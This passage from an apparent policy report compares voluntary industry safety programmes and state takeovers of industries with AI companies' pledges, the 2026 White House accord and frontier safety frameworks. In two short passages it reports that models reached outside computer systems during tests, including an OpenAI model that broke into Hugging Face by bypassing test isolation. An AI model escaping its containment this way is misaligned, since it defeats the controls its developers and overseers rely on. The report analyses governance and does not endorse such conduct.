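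The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A likely reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, voluntary commitments should work better against failures that cost the developer money, such as theft of its models, than against harms to outsiders.

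The trade association later added outside checks. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and by then required third-party verification of plant security. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants.

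These results fit the pledge game, in which better detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. Chemical plants already had to publish their emissions before certifiers existed, so outsiders could detect poor performance, but there was no penalty for it. The certifiers also examined management systems, and a company with an orderly system can still have high emissions. The White House accord of 2026 has similar weaknesses because it relies on audits of internal controls and sets no penalty.

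### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running nuclear plants and to inspect them. Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry and described its inspections. About 20 people spent five to six weeks on each inspection, including two weeks at the plant. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and graded the plant from 1 (best)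 to 5.

Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) met privately with the chief executives of nuclear utilities and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5, the worst grade, led to a shutdown, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO did not publish the grades because it believed staff speak more frankly to inspectors if the public will not read what they say.

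The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charged more to insure plants with worse grades, and its board would have considered withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to carry insurance against damage to their own plants. No statute requires a company to join INPO, but a company that left might be unable to get this insurance and so unable to operate its plants legally. Insurance therefore makes INPO's voluntary standards partly binding in practice. In 2011, the insurer could look at the grades but not keep copies. It now receives copies of INPO's evaluation reports, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

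The NRC is also the last resort when a company ignores INPO. In December 1984, inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the company did not do enough. In 1987, after more than two years of failed peer pressure, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, which INPO had no power to do. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

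The oil spill commission credits INPO with helping to reduce emergency shutdowns and cut the rate of radiation accidents sixfold since the 1980s. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The evidence for INPO's success is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, which comes from studies with a comparison group. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

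Still, the two programmes differed in ways that plausibly mattered. INPO judged how plants performed, used inspectors who knew the work, and could involve an insurer and a regulator if a company resisted. Responsible Care relied on companies to assess themselves and on embarrassment to discipline them. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King later concluded from research on several programmes that effective ones use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially.

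Nuclear operators also had unusual reasons to care about one another's safety. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any one plant. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this shared liability drove them to create INPO. Fear of public hostility after a second accident might have been enough by itself. King and Lenox, drawing on work by the political scientist Joseph Rees, add that there were few operators and that government regulation limited economic competition between them. An inspector on loan from another utility therefore didn't usually work for a competitor.

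A regulator does not help much if it leaves companies to judge themselves. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged their exposure to falling house prices.

An INPO for AI would have some of the nuclear industry's advantages, because there are few frontier developers and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. But these developers compete directly, their methods are valuable secrets, and the technology changes from month to month. The oil spill commission expected similar problems to make INPO harder to copy in offshore drilling, and also warned that companies would need assurance that cooperating on safety did not break antitrust law. AI developers also have no federal licence to lose,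 so an AI institute could inspect as thoroughly as INPO does and still be unable to stop a company that ignored it.

### Four cases of state control

The record on takeovers is relevant to a different question, whether binding regulation makes a state takeover less likely. The table sets out the legal terms of four American cases.

| Industry | Period | Legal authority | Terms for the owners | How it ended |
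|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | December 1917 to March 1920 | An army funding act of 1916 | Yearly payment based on past income | Congress returned the lines and strengthened regulation |
| Telephone and telegraph | August 1918 to July 1919 | A joint resolution of Congress in July 1918 | Negotiated payments, which for AT&T covered interest and dividends | Congress returned the lines |
| Atomic energy | State monopoly from 1946 to 1954 | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Fees for contractors and compensation for cancelled patents | Congress allowed private reactors under licence |
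| Steel | April to June 1952 | None that the Supreme Court accepted | None settled | The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful |

### Railways

The railways were among the most heavily regulated American companies before the First World War. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to oversee them, and by 1910 the commission could set maximum rates and suspend proposed increases. Federal law also prohibited competing railways from pooling their traffic.

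War orders from Europe then overloaded the rail system. The magazine Financial History reports that freight traffic rose by 32% in one year while revenue rose by only 17%, because regulators had refused some rate increases and ordered some cuts. A new law giving train crews an eight-hour day added to the wage bill. Gordon writes in *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)* that rail service virtually ceased in the severe winter of 1917–18 because of the volume of wartime traffic and the railways' lack of money and equipment to carry it.

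According to Financial History (2024), President Woodrow Wilson's two main options were to suspend most antitrust law so that the railways could run as one system, or to take them over. He took them over on 26 December 1917, using a 1916 act that let the president take control of transport in wartime. The new Railroad Administration made the rival railways cooperate. It opened the Pennsylvania Railroad's New York terminal to other companies' trains and replaced 564 separate ticket offices with 101 shared ones.

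Regulation probably made this takeover more likely. Rate controls left the railways with less money to invest, and the ban on pooling stopped them from solving the congestion together. But the war alone may have been enough. Britain took control of its railways as soon as it entered the war in August 1914, before any such breakdown.

Regulation also made the takeover easier. The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) offered each railway a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. The Interstate Commerce Commission already had the companies' accounts, so it could calculate the average, and the Act made the Commission's figure conclusive. Without years of compulsory reporting, the government would have had to argue with hundreds of companies about what they earned. Judge Williams recorded in a later case that the Northern Pacific's payment was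 about $30.1 million a year.

The other terms protected the owners' property but left them little control. The government had to return each railway in about the same condition as before. It kept any income above the guaranteed payment, and no railway could raise its dividend without the president's approval. The president could also order a company to build new track or buy equipment and charge the company for the cost. A company that disputed its payment could go to a board of referees and then to the Court of Claims.

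In the hold-up model, fear of seizure discourages investment. Guaranteeing an established railway its past income removes much of that fear, but the same guarantee would do less for a young company whose value lies in future profits. The Act let the president agree on different terms where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the three-year average unfair. A frontier developer that had made losses for three years would depend on a similar exception.

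Congress had limited federal control of the railways to 21 months after the peace treaty took effect. Railway unions wanted permanent public ownership, but Congress chose private ownership with closer supervision. The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the lines to their owners on 1 March and gave the Interstate Commerce Commission new powers over minimum rates, mergers and the sale of railway shares and bonds. Stricter regulation thus replaced state control, although earlier regulation had not prevented the takeover.

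The 1916 act stayed in force, and presidents used it to seize the railways again in 1943 and 1950 during labour disputes.

### Telephones and telegraphs

Telephone and telegraph companies faced lighter federal regulation. The Interstate Commerce Commission had authority over their interstate rates from 1910 but did little with it, while state commissions controlled most local telephone charges.

The largest company, AT&T, had also made a voluntary commitment. In 1913 it was facing an antitrust case, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson was arguing for public ownership of the telephone network. AT&T promised the Attorney General in a letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and to stop buying up competitors without approval. The commitment settled the antitrust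 dispute and may have weakened the case for public ownership for a few years.

It did not protect AT&T in 1918, when the trouble began at another company. Western Union refused to follow the National War Labor Board's recommendations on employees who joined a union, and its telegraph operators threatened to strike. Within weeks Congress authorised the president to take over the country's telephone and telegraph systems, and Burleson took charge of them on 1 August. The whole industry lost its independence because of one company's conduct, as in the example of three AI companies that a government seizes after an accident at one of them.

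Federal control was mild for the owners. AT&T's managers kept running the network, and the government agreed to cover the company's interest payments and usual dividends. Burleson raised long-distance rates and introduced a charge for installing telephones. State regulators objected, but in 1919 the Supreme Court ruled that federal control overrode their power to set rates. The takeover therefore displaced the states' binding rules on rates, and the company benefited. Higher prices made federal control unpopular, and Congress returned the lines at the end of July 1919.

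The threat of an interruption to wartime communications led to the takeover, and neither AT&T's promise nor the rate regulation addressed that threat. Similarly, an AI law about testing might do little to prevent a takeover caused by a dispute over military access.

### Atomic energy

Atomic energy in the United States began as a government programme, so there was no private industry to seize and no earlier regulation that could have prevented the state monopoly. The government paid for the plants that made the first atomic bombs, and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran them under contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made the government the only legal owner of the materials that can fuel a bomb or a reactor. It also prohibited private patents on atomic weapons and on the production of those materials.

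By the early 1950s the government wanted civilian nuclear power and worried about falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to build and own reactors if the commission licensed them, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of binding regulation replacing state ownership. Officials could accept private reactors because they could still inspect them, set conditions and withdraw a licence. The companies that gained from the change accepted regulation in exchange for being allowed into the business.

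But a licence was not enough to attract investment. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, while private insurers would cover only $60 million. Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million, 8% of the estimated worst-case property damage. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the other $500 million.

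The cap encouraged investment but weakened the incentive to prevent the largest accidents, since operators would not pay for damage above it. Congress partly restored that incentive in 1975 by making all reactor operators pay a share after a serious accident, which replaced most of the government's contribution. *Senate Hearing 107-666*, from the Congress of 2001–02, describes a fund of about $9 billion per accident, made up mostly of these deferred payments. It also raises the question of whether companies would have the money when the payments fell due. Congress has since extended the Act to the end of 2065, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

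Price-Anderson was also a promise by the government to the industry. Investors knew in advance what an accident could cost them, which made a long-lived plant easier to finance. A similar law for AI could pair a liability cap with licensing and shared payments. Critics could fairly object that the public would carry the largest risks while the companies kept the profits.

### Steel

The steel seizure of 1952 is the one case that a court stopped. The United States was fighting in Korea, and federal controls limited wages and prices. Steelworkers demanded higher pay, and the companies refused unless officials let them raise prices by more than the controls allowed. On 8 April, hours before a strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents continued to run the mills on the government's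 behalf.

The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found that no statute authorised the seizure, and that the president's command of the armed forces did not let him take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

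Earlier decisions by Congress counted heavily against Truman. In 1947 it had passed a law that let the government ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days, but had rejected a proposal to allow seizure as well. Justice Robert Jackson explained why this mattered in a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more than Black's. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category.

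Two other statutes, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, permitted some seizures, but Truman had not followed their procedures. The government's lawyers said the Act's procedure was too slow for the emergency. Congress let the Act's seizure power lapse in 1953.

Some binding regulation, the price controls on the companies, helped cause the dispute that led to the seizure, but the 1947 law helped end the seizure because it limited what the government could do in a strike. A statute that defines the government's emergency powers and leaves out seizure may therefore protect an AI company that fears a takeover better than a statute that only regulates the company. Congress could later remove that protection, and the telephone case shows how quickly it can authorise a takeover in wartime.

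The mills went back to their owners, and the strike that Truman had tried to prevent lasted until late July. It ended when the companies raised wages and the government allowed a larger price increase.

### Limits of the comparison

Four cases are too few to estimate how regulation affects the chance of a takeover, and these were chosen because the state took control. American drug makers and airlines have been under close federal regulation for decades, and the government has not taken over either industry. A fair test would include industries like these alongside the railways, as well as lightly regulated industries that the state left alone. The railways' importance to the economy may have led to both their regulation and their takeover, so someone who looked only at them could conclude that regulation leads to takeover even if it doesn't.

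War also explains much of this record. Three of the takeovers happened during a war, and the atomic monopoly grew out of one. In peacetime, a president has fewer emergency powers, and courts may be less willing to defer. A government that saw AI as a military contest might act as if it were at war, but Youngstown suggests that a court would still look for a statute authorizing its actions.

The motives differ too. Officials took over the railways, telephone lines and steel mills to keep them running, not because they feared the product was too dangerous for private hands. Atomic energy is closer to frontier AI in this respect, but the government owned that technology from the start, while private companies developed frontier AI with investors' money.

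Finally, tracks, wires and steel mills stay where they are, and most of the people who ran them kept their jobs under state control. A frontier developer's value depends more on researchers who could resign, which makes seizure less attractive in Shotts's model. The risk of resignations is a stronger deterrent if officials want the next AI model, because building it would require most of the researchers to stay. Officials could copy an existing model and run it for some time without the people who built it.

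## Studies of whether companies kept pledges made to governments

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises because American plants must report their toxic emissions. AI companies have no comparable duty to report on safety, so researchers have mostly had to rely on what the companies choose to publish. The most thorough study of this kind covers eight promises that companies made to the Biden White House.

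### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* groups the promises under safety, security and trust. For safety, companies promised to red-team their models and to share information about risks with governments and each other. For security, they promised to reward outsiders who report flaws and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. For trust, they promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems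 such as climate change and cancer.

Promises about particular models applied only to the most powerful ones. The July version covered models more powerful than any yet released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Without the change, a company well behind the frontier would have promised little. Under either version, a company could release a model weaker than its best without red-teaming it.

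The commitments have no expiry date, but the companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The text does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a state law such as SB 53 has already ended some of its promises. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments alone.

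### Scoring the signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the White House text. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised.

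The researchers accepted blog posts, research papers, model documentation and product policies that they could find by 31 December 2024, but not news reports, leaks or outside analyses. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They disagreed on 117 (24%), which the whole team then settled. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core reason for the disagreements. A company will find it easy to argue that it kept a promise if two people who have studied the promise closely cannot agree on whether it did.

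The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Points available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
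| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Applying AI to major social problems | 3 | 35% |

The 92% score for marking AI-generated content overstates how well companies kept this pledge, because it includes full scores for companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

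The paper gives two different average scores for protecting model weights because it gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. With either score, at least ten of the 16 companies earned no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three possible points. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the commitments, which were the same for companies in very different businesses.

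Vague promises were easier to keep than specific ones. All 16 companies earned the point for joining an AI safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did by giving the institute direct access to their models. They were also the only companies to show that their red-teaming covered every risk listed in the commitments.

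Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's extra two months probably do not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, matches the scores even more closely. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. All six signed in July, and Inflection was the only other July signatory, so only Inflection can help separate the effect of signing early from whatever distinguishes the forum's members. It scored 37%, about the same as the weaker September signatories. This doesn't support the idea that signing early made companies behave better, though one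 company is weak evidence. The forum's members included the largest frontier developers, which had more staff to do safety work and more reason to write about it.

### What public documents can prove

A company can keep a promise without leaving any public trace. It may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights, since the details could help a thief, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the others means only that the researchers found no proof that the company kept its word. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that each of the three points on security went to at least one company. Other companies could probably have revealed as much without helping thieves.

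Scores could also be too high, because a company could earn a point by describing a practice that it carried out badly. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

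The results on public reporting are the study's best evidence that some companies fell short. Companies had promised to publish these reports, so a missing one is much stronger evidence of a breach than it would be for a pledge that didn't require publication. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven may not have had to publish a report, because the promise covered only major releases more powerful than a company's previous best. But the eleven included Microsoft, which scored highly elsewhere in the study.

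In an earlier investigation, a year after the first signatures, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI content, but less on sharing information and on outside reports of flaws. The two sets of findings largely agree, but they could share the same errors because both rely on companies' own statements.

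Companies can also overstate how well they kept their pledges. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing information about its models. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims, which no official was responsible for checking.

Even a perfect record of compliance would not show that the pledge caused it. Wang and colleagues did not score companies before they signed, nor did they score similar companies that never signed. Their automated search included actions from the start of 2023, about six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn credit for something it had done before signing. A stronger study would measure how signatories changed after July 2023 and compare them with non-signatories over the same period.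 King and Lenox made this kind of comparison for chemical plants. Until someone does so for AI, the scores are better evidence of which companies could show compliance than of whether the White House pledge changed what they did.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These had a wider geographical reach than the White House commitments, which nine of the signatories also made. Wang and colleagues list the other seven as xAI, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, all of which except xAI are based outside the United States. A voluntary pledge has the advantage of covering all sixteen companies, since no single government could have imposed the same duties on them all.

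The main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can check whether a document exists, so this promise was easier to verify than most of those from 2023. xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit and completed it about six months later.

A framework's quality is harder to judge. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

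These gaps are directly relevant to the Seoul promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A company could meet the deadline by publishing a framework without those thresholds. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since companies never promised to manage risk as other industries do. But they also show how much freedom companies that promise to publish a plan still have to decide what it contains.

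### The White House accord of 2026

The next major pledge to an American president was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. All the companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments.

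Microsoft and Amazon, two other companies from the 2023 group, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both are among the six highest-scoring companies in the study by Wang and colleagues.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control and audit that each company should set up:

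1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

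The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duty. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, as Rugaber and colleagues reported, but they set no date or criteria for doing so. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), compared it to a constitution. Unlike a constitution, which limits what its signatories can do afterwards, the accord allows any of the companies to withdraw.

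The accord differs from the 2023 text in several ways:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mainly those more powerful than the company's previous best | Frontier models, in training as well as deployment |
| Risks named | Biological, chemical, radiological and cyber threats, self-copying, use of tools, harm to society | Biological, chemical and cyber threats, unintended access to computer systems |
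| Outside check | Independent experts contribute to red-teaming | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Who receives the results | The public, through reports on major new models | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The 2023 commitments list more dangers to test for and more items to report publicly than the accord does. The accord is clearer about who should do the checking, and it covers models that are still in training, which matters because a model can do harm before release. Mascellino links the wording on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Neither text states how much risk is too much or what result should stop a release.

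The accord also improves verification on paper, because the 2023 commitments had no auditor. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the greatest risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules requiring accredited auditors, but the gap is real. Two companies could both keep this promise with audits of very different quality.

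The public may learn less under the accord than it did under the 2023 commitments. None of the four layers includes a public report, and the auditor's findings go to the board. If companies keep those findings private, outsiders will not be able to repeat the study by Wang and colleagues for the accord's central promises.

Neither text contains a penalty, though officials are assigned to follow up on the accord. In October Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force soon told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A warning from officials who control contracts and investigations may well influence a company.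 But the company cannot know the consequences of a breach in advance, and officials could treat a favoured company more leniently than its rival.

### Compliance by December 2026

By early December it was too soon to tell whether companies were keeping the accord. The original text contained no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By the earliest, 31 December, each company should have hired its auditor, formed its internal team and announced a timetable for technical controls. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

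Meeting these deadlines will not necessarily mean that a company has changed, because the six companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). A company may also have a control that does not work. OpenAI already had a mechanism to isolate its models from the internet during tests, but the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face bypassed it. The auditors' findings would therefore be much better evidence than news that the companies had hired them.

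### The case for and against such pledges

The clearest advantage of voluntary pledges is speed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing, a source told Gold (2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*). In California, a year passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. AI models can improve a great deal in a year, so a weak promise now may prevent some harm that a strong law would come too late to stop.

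Part of the reason for the speed is that a company due to follow the rules reportedly drafted them. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the accord "a start" that "the whole industry could come to". A text that every company can accept probably omits whatever the least willing company would refuse. The accord does not mention speed, release decisions or penalties, which is consistent with that, although nobody has shown that the drafters considered these and dropped them.

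Wildeford argues that pledges can also show which practices work. Wang and colleagues add that a company keeping a voluntary promise can think about more than avoiding legal trouble. Governments can also learn to write better pledges. When the Biden White House obtained promises in 2024 to combat AI-generated sexual images, it gave Meta and Microsoft separate tasks suited to their platforms, whereas the 2023 text treated all companies alike.

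Learning from voluntary commitments depends on someone recording the results, and the White House set up no system for this in 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment, especially anything they would not have done otherwise. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its promises alongside its actions. If every signatory had published one, the researchers could have spent less time searching for documents and more time judging whether the actions were adequate.

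Critics also worry that a company can carry out only part of a pledge, or none of it, and still look responsible to the public. If people are reassured too easily, they may stop asking for a law, as in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. Some pledges also need several companies to act together, which is harder to arrange when participation is voluntary.

Supporters can reply that voluntary pledges serve as early versions of laws. The stated purpose of the 2023 text is to advance a "legal and policy regime" for generative AI, and proposals in Congress would now make duties like those in the accord compulsory. According to Basu, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were finished.

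A law that copied the accord word for word would require audits without defining an auditor, so lawmakers would need to decide who may carry out an audit and what it must cover. Desai wants the signatories to start now by setting minimum qualifications for auditors and requiring auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. The first voluntary audits could help lawmakers choose their rules if the companies share the results with outsiders.

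## How companies wrote and rewrote their own safety frameworks

Pledges to governments leave companies to work out most of the detail in their own safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. The frameworks are more specific than the pledges, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten theirs.

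### How an if-then promise works

A framework consists mainly of conditional promises. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards before going further. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted a way to handle risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly.

The logic is easiest to follow in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a major rewrite. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it had four steps:

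1. Threshold: The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use these weapons.
2. Test: Anthropic fully tests any model that is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. The testers use versions without the safety training that could hide what the model can do.
3. Safeguard: If the model may have reached the threshold, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 Standard. This combines protections against misuse with security against most of the people who might try to steal the model's weights.
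4. Halt: If the ASL-3 protections are not ready, Anthropic uses temporary measures that are equally strong. If it has none, it withdraws the model or deletes the weights. It also pauses the training of any model that is at least as capable until its security meets the standard.

Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. Newer models soon passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold.

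### Three frameworks compared

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Set for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" |
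| Safeguard | The company's own plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Plans that the company prepares before a model reaches the level |
| If the safeguard is missing | A promise to delay in two competitive situations | No release at High, and a halt to development at Critical | An aim, announced in 2025, to tell governments about serious risks |
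| Outside review | Required if a very capable model's risk report has major redactions | If the company thinks it necessary and can arrange it | "Where required or appropriate" |
| Final decision | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, with the board in some cases | Company leadership, after advice from an internal group | Internal judgement |

OpenAI makes the firmest promise about stopping, but it does not define how much risk may remain when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, called the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

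Google DeepMind's framework also leaves the company much freedom over what it tells governments. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind (2025) "aims" to share information with the authorities where this would help the development of safe AI. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the 2026 update an improvement overall but found that its new governance section was thin and that outside accountability was limited.

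Anthropic and OpenAI have also published separate documents on how they meet laws such as SB 53. OpenAI (2026) notes that its main framework includes practices that go beyond those legal requirements, so a regulator may be unable to enforce some of the company's strongest promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic kept a similar promise in the 2025 version: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

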